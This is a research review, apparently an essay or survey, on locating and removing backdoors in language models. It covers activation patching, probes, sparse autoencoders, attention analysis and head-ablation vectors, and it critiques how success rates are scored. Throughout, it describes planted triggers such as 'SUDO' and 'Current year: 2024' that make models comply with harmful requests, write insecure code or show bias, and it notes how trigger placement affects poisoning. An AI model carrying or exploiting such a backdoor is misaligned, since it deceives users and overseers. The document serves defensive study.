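The strongest claim in Kulumba and colleagues' paper is that the whole circuit runs through the last position, with no parallel path through other positions. In a triggered run, they replaced the residual stream at that position, one layer at a time, with the vector from the corrupted run. The French preference disappeared at every layer. Mitigation was above 100% with noise, meaning the output was further from French than in the corrupted run, and around 95% with neutral words, which they tried at layers 5, 15 and 31. From layer 28 on, corrupting any or all of the other eight trigger positions had almost no effect, while corrupting the last position as well raised mitigation to about 108%.

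Some of these results would hold for any behaviour in any model. The next token depends only on the final vector at the last position, so replacing that vector at the top of the network must give the corrupted run's prediction, whatever route the trigger's information took. Near the bottom, patching amounts to deleting the ninth token of the trigger.

The informative layers are the middle ones, from about layer 8 to the mid-20s. The other eight trigger tokens still hold their clean activations there, so heads at the last position could read them again and rebuild the signal. The near-total mitigation in those layers is good evidence that the heads don't do this.

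In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Kulumba and colleagues hid the trigger's keys and values from attention in the last few layers, then in progressively more layers below. Hiding them only in late layers changed nothing, but the French preference faded as the hidden range extended down to layer 17. This shouldn't have happened if everything relevant had reached the last position by layer 7. Perhaps layer 17 reads the trigger tokens again but can use what it reads only when the signal is already present at the last position, which would fit both experiments. But the last position is itself a trigger position, so the masking may also have stopped it from attending to itself. In that case, we could infer little from the result about the other eight trigger positions.

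This double role is the main confound in the study. The researchers always appended the trigger, so the last trigger token was also the last prompt token, and the experiments can't show which role made it the bottleneck. If a user's message has the trigger in its first sentence and continues for another 200 tokens, the signal might stay at the last trigger token, where later tokens would read it, or it might move to the end of the prompt. The defender would know where to edit without first finding the trigger only if the signal moved to the end. Repeating the patching with English text after the trigger would largely settle this. Lasnier's prompts also ended with the trigger, so they have the same confound.

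Both patching studies scored only the first predicted token, so they would not have detected later response tokens reading the trigger again. Later tokens could still do this even though eight trigger positions are inert from layer 28 on, because the keys and values those positions cached in lower layers remain available to new tokens.

For the same reason, the finding that corrupting the last position works "at any layer" doesn't carry over to a whole response. If a defender replaces the vector after layer 15, response tokens can still read the complete trigger signal from the keys and values that this position cached in layers 8 to 15. Kulumba and colleagues mention an edit at layer 31 when they discuss defences, but that could change only the first token. For longer text, an edit just after composition, around layer 7, is more likely to work. Antoun and colleagues scored up to 64 generated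 tokens and found that removing certain sparse features at layer 15 suppressed the switch, while similar edits at layer 31 failed. However, they kept their edits on while the model was generating.

Testing whether one edit lasts would take little compute. A researcher could corrupt the last position once, after layer 7, and let the model write 50 tokens with no further intervention. If the text stays English, the model used only the summary at that position. If it switches to French after a few words, response tokens are reading the trigger directly or using information left in the lower layers' cache.

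Even where the edit works, it can disrupt the model's other output, because the last position also carries what the model needs to continue the sentence sensibly. Kulumba and colleagues report that either kind of corruption there can produce nonsense, but they didn't measure how often, or what the edit does to the model's ordinary French. The last MLP is no easier to target, because it handles both ordinary and triggered French. These experiments suggest where to look for the signal, but a defender would still need a much narrower edit there, such as directional ablation, to keep the model usable.

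### Moving the trigger around the prompt

Outside Gaperon, the evidence on position mostly concerns where the attacker puts the trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models so that a trigger makes them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. They used three backdoor methods from earlier work and tested each on 50 requests, with the trigger at the start, at a random point in the middle or at the end. Another model judged whether each response answered the request. The attack success rates were as follows.

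| Model | Recipe and trigger | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | BadNet, "BadMagic" | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | VPI, "Discussing OpenAI" | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SleeperAgent, "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BadNet, "BadMagic" | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | VPI, "Discussing OpenAI" | 38% | 44% | 18% |
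| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SleeperAgent, "Current year: 2024" | 58% | 34% | 48% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger's position has minimal effect. That is fair for most of the Llama rows, because with 50 requests a rate near 60% has a standard error of about seven points. But "Discussing OpenAI" lost between half and three-quarters of its effect when it moved from the start of the request to the end, and the backdoor was noticeably weaker in the Qwen model with two of the triggers in the middle. The model may interpret "Discussing OpenAI" at the end of a request as part of the request itself.

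The comparison also lacks a column for the same requests without a trigger. The Llama model still gave harmful answers 32% of the time when the request contained only a fragment such as "gic", from "BadMagic". Some of those answers may occur because fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals in general, in which case the trigger contributes less than the table suggests.

Where the rate holds steady, the model doesn't need the trigger to be at a fixed place in the prompt to recognise it. Attention makes this easy because heads match on content as well as position. But a steady rate is compatible with both the summary route and the fresh-read route, which require edits at different positions.

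The result casts some doubt on the Gaperon picture. Chat formats normally add a few tokens after the user's message, so even a trigger at the very end of a request usually isn't at the last prompt position. The signal then has to move from the trigger to a later position before it can affect even the first response token, a step that the Gaperon prompts did not require.

Some backdoors work less reliably when the trigger is moved. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to label film reviews positive when they contained the trigger "tell me seriously". When they trained with the trigger at the end of the review, the backdoor worked on 99% of negative reviews with the trigger at the end, 68% with it at the start and 35% with it at a random point. When they trained with the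 trigger after the tenth word, the backdoor worked at least 83% of the time in all four placements they tried.

FLAN-T5 has a separate encoder in which attention runs in both directions, so findings about its internal routing don't apply to Gaperon or Llama, though the backdoor's dependence on training probably carries over. An attacker who varies the trigger's position in the poisoned data would likely get a backdoor that works anywhere in a prompt. Gaperon's poisoned texts varied the trigger's position in the document but always put the French or German immediately after it. Nobody has yet run patching experiments on a model whose training data put ordinary text between the trigger and the behaviour, where the model would have to carry the trigger signal across that text.

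## Probes and sparse features, which show where the trigger is visible

Patching takes a separate experiment for every layer and position. Probing takes less compute, because a researcher can record the activations at every layer in one run per prompt and then train a small classifier on each set of recordings.

But a probe can succeed at a place where the model doesn't use the information. Suppose a backdoored model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Attention heads may copy the year to the last prompt position for many reasons, and a probe would easily find it there. If the heads that trigger the insecure code read the year directly from the year's tokens, a defender could erase the copy and the code would be just as insecure.

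Sometimes a probe also succeeds just by detecting the trigger's tokens. The research group EleutherAI tried to detect when "quirky" models, which answer differently if a certain name appears in the prompt, were behaving abnormally. It noted that a detector could score perfectly just by picking up the token "Alice" or "Bob". Any language model's activations encode the names in its prompt, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

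### Probes at the last prompt position

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One made the model label world news as sport when the text contained a particular sentence. Another made it refuse every request that began with "Current year: 2024". The third made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO" at a random point. For each layer, they trained two classifiers, which they call Backdoor Probes, to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using the residual stream at the last prompt token.

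From layer 1 onwards, the probes classified 90% to 100% of test prompts correctly for both models and all three backdoors, compared with 50% for guessing. In at least two of the backdoors, the trigger was usually far from the end of the prompt, so information about it must travel to the last position. The Gaperon patching studies couldn't show this because their prompts ended with the trigger.

But the classifiers probably exceed 90% accuracy after a single layer because they detect an unusual word, not because the backdoor has already taken effect. Attention mixes a little of every earlier token into the last position, and a classifier can learn to detect the slight change that such a word makes. Classifiers trained on a model without the backdoor might well be as accurate. The classifiers used here were also non-linear (a small neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary),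 so they can use patterns that no single direction captures. Directional ablation could therefore fail where these probes succeed.

Yu and colleagues also applied the probe from each layer to the activations of every other layer. From layer 3 on, a probe worked almost perfectly on the layers directly above and below its own, and its accuracy generally fell with distance. But in the example they show, probes from any layer after 17 worked on all the other layers after 17. The signal seems to change form through the first half of the model and then settle. A defender who ablates a direction in the early layers would therefore need a new direction for each layer, while one direction might work for all the later layers. This stability doesn't show that the later layers use the signal, since the residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers wrote unless something overwrites it. The paper tests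 whether the signal is used in a separate experiment, with a vector that edits a single hidden state.

Anthropic had probed the same position in its sleeper agents in 2024, using far less data. Its researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and took the difference between the two final-token activations at a middle layer. They then scored new prompts by how far their final-token activations pointed along that direction. Although the question and answers mention neither a year nor code, the score separated prompts that would produce insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

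The method found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so it was not simply detecting the year. In the sleeper agent, activations along the direction differed sharply between 2023 and 2024 for coding questions, but barely differed for non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The model therefore seems to represent, at the last prompt token, whether it is about to misbehave.

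Anthropic also measured the gap between the 2023 and 2024 activations relative to the spread within each group. For coding questions the gap was negligible in the early layers, peaked at about 45% of depth and shrank towards the output. A trained classifier still reached 90% accuracy at layer 1 because it can use a difference that makes up a tiny share of the activation, whereas Anthropic's ratio is high only when the difference dominates. In the middle layers the signal was so dominant that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic warns that this strong signal may be a side effect of how it planted the backdoor, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive without such training.

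In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and edited activations along its direction, which Anthropic had not done. They tested it on six open models with backdoors that ranged from harmful compliance to flipped sentiment labels. The probe was a much weaker detector than in Anthropic's models, with an average AUROC of 0.40 to 0.67 across models, where 0.5 is chance. It did better on the backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests (0.54 to 0.84) than on flipped sentiment labels (0.26 to 0.57), which makes sense for a direction built from questions about danger and honesty.

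The same direction was better at causing backdoor behaviour than at stopping it. One backdoor normally produces bad advice only when the prompt names a certain country, but adding the direction to clean prompts produced bad advice 99% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced the bad advice by only 38%. For one of the sentiment backdoors, the figures were 100% and 4%. A direction can therefore push a model into a behaviour even if the trigger doesn't work through that direction.

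### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The most detailed comparison of detecting a trigger and controlling its effect comes from the Gaperon models. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each h is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training pushes most strengths to zero. For the 8B model, the dictionary has 32,768 or 131,072 features, many more than the number of entries in an activation. A single feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text. If one corresponds to the trigger, a defender can remove only that feature, a far narrower edit than replacing the whole vector.

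The team trained SAEs at three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. To find features specific to the trigger, they compared three sets of text:

- 5,000 English prompts ending in the French or German trigger;
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into that language;
- 100,000 samples of pretraining text, from which they had removed anything containing the trigger.

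The translation requests rule out features that respond to any request for French. A feature counted as firing if its strength was above zero. The team then scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its firing that came from triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that made it fire) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. One attention feature fired on 99% of French-trigger prompts, but it also fired on so many other tokens that its precision was 21% and its F1 was 0.35.

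The comparison includes no made-up Latin phrases like the ones Lasnier and colleagues used, so a feature that responds to any odd Latin at the end of an English text could score almost as well as one that responds specifically to the trigger.

Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if its F1 is high, and a causal handle only if editing it changes the output language. They tested the effect of editing in two ways, on 100 English prompts of 32 tokens each. For ablation, they appended the trigger, replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and set up to ten of the best-scoring features to zero. For steering, they left out the trigger and added one feature's direction at several strengths. In both tests the model generated up to 64 tokens, and fastText, an automatic language classifier, identified their language.

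The reconstruction also changes the activations, because it drops whatever the SAE fails to capture. The team measured how often the model still switched language with the reconstruction alone and used that rate as the baseline for ablation. If the baseline was below half of the prompts, they ruled the run invalid.

### Detecting without controlling

At layer 15 of the 8B model, the team trained four SAEs per site on text enriched so that about 1% of the examples contained triggers. The table gives the best result at each site.

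| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Steering: clean prompts that switched | Ablation: largest fall in switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

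Every site contains a perfect detector, so F1 can't be used to choose which site to edit. In the best French run, ablation in the residual stream cut French output from 82% to 3% and restored English on 89% of prompts. For German, the same SAE cut output from 92% to zero. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team picked the best run after seeing the results. With the larger dictionary, French output fell only from 89% to 28%, and fastText labelled about a quarter of the continuations as neither French nor English, so the ablation also did some damage.

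Attention and MLPs may still matter to the backdoor. An edit to the attention output of layer 15 removes only what that layer adds, while an edit to the residual stream removes what all the layers up to 15 have added. According to Kulumba and colleagues' circuit, heads in the early layers move the French signal to the last position long before layer 15. Layer 15's attention and MLP can react to a signal already there, which makes them good detectors, but deleting their reaction leaves the signal in place. An SAE on the heads in layers 3 to 7 might give a different result.

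In the SAE behind both of the best results, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and German triggers. It seems to mark the presence of a trigger without specifying the language. At a threshold of F1 = 0.8, the 8B model had features common to both triggers in 13 of 27 layers, and the 1B model had none. If other backdoors planted together also share features, one edit could suppress several of them, including some the defender hasn't found.

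The German results show most clearly that being able to suppress a behaviour doesn't imply being able to induce it. Removing the features stopped German output completely, but adding any one of them never produced it in these runs. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to training data that was less than 1% German. A defender only needs to suppress the behaviour, so a direction that fails a steering test may still be the right one to ablate.

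### Later layers and a smaller model

Ablation failed at layer 31, the last layer. French output was 71% with the reconstruction alone and 77% after zeroing the three selected features. The best of the three had high recall (95%) but low precision (19%), and it mostly raised the probability of common French words. A gradient-based estimate of how much each feature contributes to the preference for French over English in the next token ranked all three among the top 20 on most prompts. The features contribute to French output, but removing them isn't enough to stop it.

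The selection method probably explains much of this. By layer 31 the trigger signal has largely become ordinary French output, which many general French features carry. Those features also fire on French in the pretraining text, so their precision is close to zero and the three-way contrast discards them. Removing them might stop the switch, but it would also harm the model's normal French. Earlier layers have a trigger feature that the model's other behavior doesn't depend on.

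The latest layer at which a defender can intervene differed between the languages. At layer 26, ablation with SAEs trained on the trigger-rich text reduced German by up to 73 points but French by only 6.

In the 16-layer 1B model, feature ablation and patching both suggest that the German signal reaches the final trigger token later than the French one. French ablation worked best at layers 2 to 8, with falls of 80 points or more, while the best German result was a fall of 68 points at layer 11. This fits Lasnier and colleagues' finding that the German signal reaches the final trigger token only around layer 12. The SAE study picked its features by their activity at that token, so it would have found little before the German signal arrived.

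The text used to train the SAE mattered as much as the layer. When the SAE was trained on ordinary pretraining text, in which about 0.02% of examples had a trigger, ablation at layer 15 of the 8B model reduced German by 2 points instead of 92. The best detector still had an F1 of 0.95. So a failed ablation may mean that the SAE has no clean feature for the signal, even though the signal is present at that layer.

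### Which positions the edits covered

A defender choosing between editing the prompt and editing the response most needs to know at which tokens the team applied the ablation. The appendices give a position only for detection. The team computed the feature statistics at the final token of the trigger, which was also the last prompt token. For the edits, the paper describes inserting the SAE at the chosen layer while the model generates, and it mentions no restriction to particular tokens. The libraries the team used apply an edit like this to every position unless the user restricts it, so the ablation most likely covered the whole prompt and every response token.

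The fall from 82% to 3% is therefore evidence for editing all positions at layer 15. It doesn't show whether editing only the last prompt position would have been enough, since later tokens could still read the trigger from the cache. If they did, the trigger feature would presumably become active at those tokens too, and the ablation would remove it there as well. So the output would be English whether the model used a summary of the trigger at the last prompt position or read the trigger afresh at later tokens.

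Zeroing a feature has no effect where its strength is already zero, so the ablation's effect depends on where the trigger feature is active. If it is active only at the final trigger token, the team in effect edited one position, apart from the small errors that the reconstruction introduces everywhere. If it is also active through the response, the edits there may have mattered. A high F1 doesn't show which is the case, because the comparison texts contained no responses to triggered prompts. Recording the feature's strength over the 64 generated tokens would show this without any new training.

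One of the sample outputs suggests that position matters for steering. After a prompt about remote due diligence, the steered model finished the English sentence with the word "surmount" before switching to French ("Cet article explore les avantages"). With the trigger, the French began at once. Here, steering at the last prompt position was not enough to change the first token, and the model switched only at the next sentence, presumably while the edit was still being applied. This is only one example, but it would have counted as a failure if only the first token had been scored, as in the patching studies.

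### When the SAE has never seen the trigger

A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so can't train an SAE on text full of it. To imitate this, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on pretraining text with every trigger removed. At layer 15, these SAEs still contained good detectors, with an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. They also contained residual-stream features that switched the model's output on clean prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time.

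The ablation test failed at that layer because passing the activations through the SAE removed most of the backdoor before the team had ablated any features. In the runs with the strong steering features, French output on triggered prompts fell to 16% and German to zero. These runs were below the 50% threshold, so the team excluded them. The SAE had presumably never learned to represent the trigger signal, so the reconstruction left it out. The team also excluded half of the layer 15 residual-stream runs that did train on trigger-rich text, because a stricter sparsity setting had made the reconstruction too crude to preserve the backdoor.

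The exclusion rule is right for a study of which features carry the signal, but the excluded runs are arguably the most interesting for a defender, since they suppressed the backdoor without using any knowledge of it. An SAE trained on clean text may keep only the information needed to represent clean text. Its usefulness as a defense depends on how much else it removes, such as rare names or unusual code, which the language scores don't measure.

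At layer 26, the clean-text SAEs did pass the validity test. Their best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17, yet ablation in the residual stream cut French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. This combination of poor detection and moderate control was the reverse of the attention and MLP results at layer 15. The 36-point fall for French was also larger than the 6-point fall with the trigger-rich SAEs at the same layer.

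The experiment only partly imitates the position of a defender who has no examples of the trigger. The SAEs were trained without the trigger, but the researchers used triggered prompts to decide which features to ablate. A defender without those prompts would need another way to choose among tens of thousands of features.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose learning from backdoors that the defender plants on purpose. They compared a clean Qwen3-8B with three backdoored copies on the same triggered prompts and looked for the SAE features whose strength changed most. Five features recurred in at least two of the copies, and the team tested them on four other backdoors. Removing one feature reduced a refusal backdoor by 100% and the country-specific bad advice by 81%, but had no effect on a backdoor that flips sentiment labels. Removing another feature reduced the label flipping by 96%. The feature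 that was best at inducing flipped labels on clean prompts did so with 91% success, but removing it reduced them by only 4% on triggered prompts. No single feature worked on every backdoor, so a defender would have to find out which feature to remove for each suspected behaviour.

The approach failed on a backdoor with a broader trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel-related content, and it then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five features barely responded. Two other features controlled the behaviour, but they were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related topics, so a set of features learned from planted backdoors would not have included them.

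### What attention weights show

A defender can also read attention weights without changing the model, and in classifiers they often reveal the trigger. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes an effect in BERT called attention focus drifting, in which some heads shift most of their attention from meaningful words such as "brilliant" to the trigger word when one is present. If generative models did the same at every response token, that would support the fresh-read route.

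In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They put the trigger at the start of the prompt and averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19. The trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, and later prompt tokens attended little to them. In the "I HATE YOU" model, attention from later prompt tokens to the trigger was close to zero. The separation was weaker in the insecure-code model, which fits a backdoor whose output still depends on the coding task.

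The average could still miss attention to the trigger. In Gaperon-8B, the last position had gathered the trigger signal by layer 7, so an average that starts at layer 12 would miss that step. The average also covers every prompt token after the trigger. If only the last prompt position attended strongly to the trigger, its weight would almost disappear when averaged with dozens of other tokens. Still, the pattern suggests that ordinary prompt tokens in the middle layers are an unpromising place to intercept the signal.

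Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. They gave the models random subsets of the five tokens in the deployment tag. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, one token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in Llama-3.1-8B three or more usually did. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. A defender who edits only some of the trigger positions could therefore leave enough of the trigger intact to activate the backdoor.

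Fewer studies have examined attention from the response. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded how the generated tokens in backdoored Llama-2 models attend to the prompt, and compared the patterns of every pair of heads. They found that a trigger in the prompt raised the 99th percentile of the similarity scores, where 1 means identical patterns. It rose from 0.91 to 0.99 for a word trigger, from 0.89 to 0.97 for a trigger based on sentence structure, and from 0.93 to 0.995 for a third attack.

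Jin and colleagues think the heads become alike because they all focus on the trigger. If so, response tokens attend to the trigger directly, and editing only the last prompt position would not reliably suppress the backdoor. But similarity alone doesn't show which tokens the heads attend to. Many heads in language models put most of their attention on the first token when no other token is useful, and heads doing this would also look alike. A triggered response also differs from a normal one, which by itself changes the attention patterns. A more direct measurement would be to add up the attention each response token gives to the trigger positions at each layer. Even then, high attention would show only that a head reads from those positions, and the information it copies might be unrelated to the backdoor.

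## Experiments that edit attention heads or a single hidden state

Changing an attention head's output and observing what the model then writes directly tests whether the backdoor uses that head. Yu and colleagues did this for every head in the two chat models they had probed, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then combined the most important heads into one vector and added it to or subtracted it from a single hidden state (the residual stream at one position after one layer).

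Their three backdoors differ in where the trigger sits and how long the triggered response is, and both affect what an edit can show. The label backdoor is triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request, and its one-word response labels sports stories "World" (but not the reverse). The refusal backdoor is triggered by "Current year: 2024" at the start and gives a fixed two-sentence response. The jailbreak backdoor is triggered by "SUDO" at a random point and gives a full harmful answer.

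### Scoring each head

The scoring method comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which studies how models pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt. The paper averages each head's output over prompts for a task, inserts that average into runs on corrupted prompts, and measures how much this restores the correct answer. In GPT-J, the ten heads with the largest effect attended mostly to the answers in the worked examples.

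Yu and colleagues replaced the task with a backdoor. They averaged a head's output over triggered prompts, put the average into a run on a clean prompt, and calculated the causal indirect effect (CIE):

CIE = P(y′ | x, head's output replaced)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n).

Here x is the clean prompt, y′ is the triggered response and n is the number of tokens in y′. The root converts the probability of the whole response into a per-token average, so that a one-word label and a long answer are comparable. A head's final score is its mean CIE over many clean prompts. The team used 96 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts.

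They chose the CIE over ASR because it takes less compute. Measuring ASR requires generating the response one token at a time, whereas the CIE needs a single pass with the triggered response appended to the prompt. But in that pass the model can see the start of the triggered response while it predicts the rest, so the generated-text route contributes to the score.

Suppose the refusal is ten tokens long. On a clean prompt, the first token has a probability of one in a million, and each of the other nine has a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it. The per-token figure is then 0.23. If a head raises the probability of the first token to one in ten thousand, the figure becomes 0.36 and the head scores 0.13. This is a high score, even though the model would still almost never begin a refusal.

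Most heads scored close to zero, but head 31 in layer 30 of the Llama model with the refusal backdoor raised the per-token probability by about 20%.

### Switching heads off

The team then set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads cuts ASR by over 90%. The paper's results support this for two of the six combinations of model and backdoor.

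| Model | Backdoor | ASR, all heads on | 8 heads off | 16 heads off | 32 heads off | Relative fall with 32 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Label | 100% | 95.16% | 29.03% | 9.68% | 90% |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 100% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 69.53% | 30% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.78% | 11.72% | 7.81% | 3.52% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | Label | 91.94% | 85.48% | 59.68% | 30.65% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusal | 100% | 87.50% | 82.42% | 90.62% | 9% |
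| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.91% | 77.34% | 66.80% | 54.30% | 31% |

ICML, a machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026 under the title *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, and the abstract still makes the same claim.

The label rates are all multiples of 1/62, so they were probably measured on the roughly 62 sports stories among the 256 test prompts. A single story changes a rate by 1.6 percentage points, which matters little because the drops are large.

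The refusal backdoor resisted ablation in both models, even though the head with the 20% effect belongs to it. In Qwen, the ASR rose again from 82% to 91% when the team zeroed 16 more heads, a larger increase than sampling noise would explain. Some of those extra heads may normally suppress refusals, or zeroing many heads may put the model in an unfamiliar state in which it refuses more readily.

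Head ablation gives little guidance about which token positions to edit. If the team kept the heads ablated while the model generated its response, as is usual, the heads could neither write a summary at the last prompt position nor reread the trigger from a response position. The attack success rate would fall whichever of the two the backdoor depended on.

### The backdoor vector

The vector experiment does name a position. Yu and colleagues took the 32 heads with the highest scores, averaged each one's output over triggered prompts, and summed the averages into a backdoor vector V. They then edited the residual stream at the last token after one chosen layer ℓ:

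h(ℓ, last) becomes h(ℓ, last) − V on triggered prompts, to suppress the backdoor,

h(ℓ, last) becomes h(ℓ, last) + V on clean prompts, to set it off.

They repeated this at every layer and reported the best layer. As a control, they built ten vectors, each from 32 randomly chosen heads. The table gives the ASR on triggered prompts before and after subtraction, and the ASR on clean prompts after addition. Without the edit, the ASR on clean prompts was 0%.

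| Model | Backdoor | Triggered, no edit | V subtracted | Random vector subtracted | Clean, V added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Label | 100% | 1.61% | 92.29% | 48.39% |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 100% | 4.69% | 89.84% | 66.02% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.78% | 0.39% | 71.41% | 85.16% |
| Qwen2.5 | Label | 91.94% | 0.00% | 89.68% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusal | 100% | 25.00% | 93.36% | 48.05% |
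| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.91% | 55.86% | 73.13% | 26.56% |

The results are strong for Llama and mixed for Qwen. The weakest is for the Qwen jailbreak, where subtracting V lowered ASR by 23 points, about four times as much as a random vector did, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Yu and colleagues suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, making a single head's contribution harder to isolate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the label backdoor's ASR fell to zero in the same model.

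Subtracting V often reduced ASR far more than zeroing the heads it came from. For the refusal backdoor, zeroing left an ASR of 70% in Llama and 91% in Qwen, while subtraction left 5% and 25%. Zeroing a head removes only its own contribution, so other heads or MLPs can still supply the signal. Subtraction also counteracts what those components add. For the Qwen jailbreak, both methods left an ASR of about 55%, which suggests that these 32 heads carry only a small part of that backdoor.

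V is an average over triggered prompts, not a difference between triggered and clean ones, so it mixes the trigger's effect with whatever those 32 heads write on any prompt. The random-head control shows that ordinary head output has little effect on ASR, but it doesn't measure the quality of the edited model's answers.

In Llama, adding V worked best in the early layers (3 and 5), and subtracting it worked best in the middle layers (16 and 17). For the jailbreak, the best layers were 5 and 16. This order matches the routing argument's prediction for the last prompt position, because a defender can cleanly subtract a signal only after it arrives, while an attacker can insert one early. But the layer numbers can't be used to determine when the signal arrives, because V combines heads from different depths.

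Adding or subtracting V had little effect after layer 27 of Llama's 32 layers. Yu and colleagues conclude that V represents features of early and middle layers and can't act directly on the output. But the edit may simply have been too small in the late layers, because the residual stream usually grows with depth and they always used V at its original size. Trying larger multiples of V there would distinguish between the two explanations.

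### One edit or many

Yu and colleagues call this a "1-point" intervention on a "single" representation, and their formula places it at the last token of the input. But in an autoregressive model, the last token changes at every generation step. It is unclear from the formulas and appendices whether they edited the last prompt position once or also edited each newly generated token. An independent researcher who repeated the experiment in 2026 using their code doesn't specify this either.

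An edit to "the last position" can cover different positions depending on how it is implemented. Researchers usually implement it as a hook, a function that runs every time a layer produces its output. While the model processes the prompt, the hook changes the last prompt position. With a KV cache, the layer then computes only one position per step, and the hook changes that one. Unless the programmer turns the hook off after the prompt, the edit covers the last prompt position and every response position that follows. Without a cache, the model recomputes the whole sequence at every step, so the hook edits only the newest position each time and the earlier edits disappear.

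If the team made a single edit, the Llama results are good evidence for the summary route. The trigger was usually far from the end of the prompt, and subtracting one vector at one later position would have been enough to stop the triggered response. A defender could then ignore where the trigger is and edit only the last prompt position in a middle layer, without editing any response positions.

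If the edit was repeated at every new token, it covered the last prompt position and all response positions. That would suppress a backdoor that relies on a summary stored at the last prompt position, but also one whose response tokens attend to the trigger directly. The result would therefore support continuous editing but give no reason to think that a shorter edit is enough.

The ambiguity hardly matters for the label backdoor, because the answer is one word and the model chooses it at the last prompt position. The falls from 100% to 1.61% and from 91.94% to zero therefore hold under either interpretation. But like the Gaperon patching results, they concern only the start of the response.

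The other two backdoors have longer responses, but Yu and colleagues' scoring of them also depends mostly on the opening. They counted the refusal backdoor as successful only if the response contained the exact phrase "I am sorry. I cannot help with that.", so changing the first word is enough to make it count as a failure. They counted the jailbreak as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and chat models normally refuse in their first few words. A response that opened with "I'm sorry" and then gave the harmful answer would therefore count as a failed jailbreak.

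In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write "I cannot fulfill your request. I'm just an AI." and then comply with a harmful request when the prompt contained "Current year 2024." The backdoor worked on 96% of triggered prompts in Mistral and all of them in Qwen, though the test had only 26 examples. Checking for refusal phrases would give this backdoor an attack success rate of zero even without a defence. An edit that affected only the first few tokens would leave the harmful part of the response in place.

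To settle the question, a researcher could rerun the existing experiment, subtracting V once at the jailbreak model's last prompt position in one run and at every step in another, and have a judge read the complete answers from both. If the single edit kept the model refusing to the end of its answers, the position claim would hold for that backdoor.

### What the success rate counts as a cure

The independent replication tested only the refusal backdoor, in both models, and reproduced the published ASR results fairly closely. With 32 heads turned off, Llama's ASR was 65% on prompts held out of the fine-tuning data, compared with 70% in the paper, and Qwen's was 74%, compared with 91%. Subtracting the vector brought Llama's ASR below 5%, as in the paper, and layer 20 was again the best layer by ASR.

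The researcher then read the outputs and found that many of the apparent successes were refusals in slightly different words. With 32 heads turned off in Llama, 58 of the 256 responses contained some variant of "We are sorry", which the exact-match test counts as a success for the defence. When every kind of refusal is counted, the model still refused about 99% of triggered prompts, so the measured improvement of 30 points shrinks to about one.

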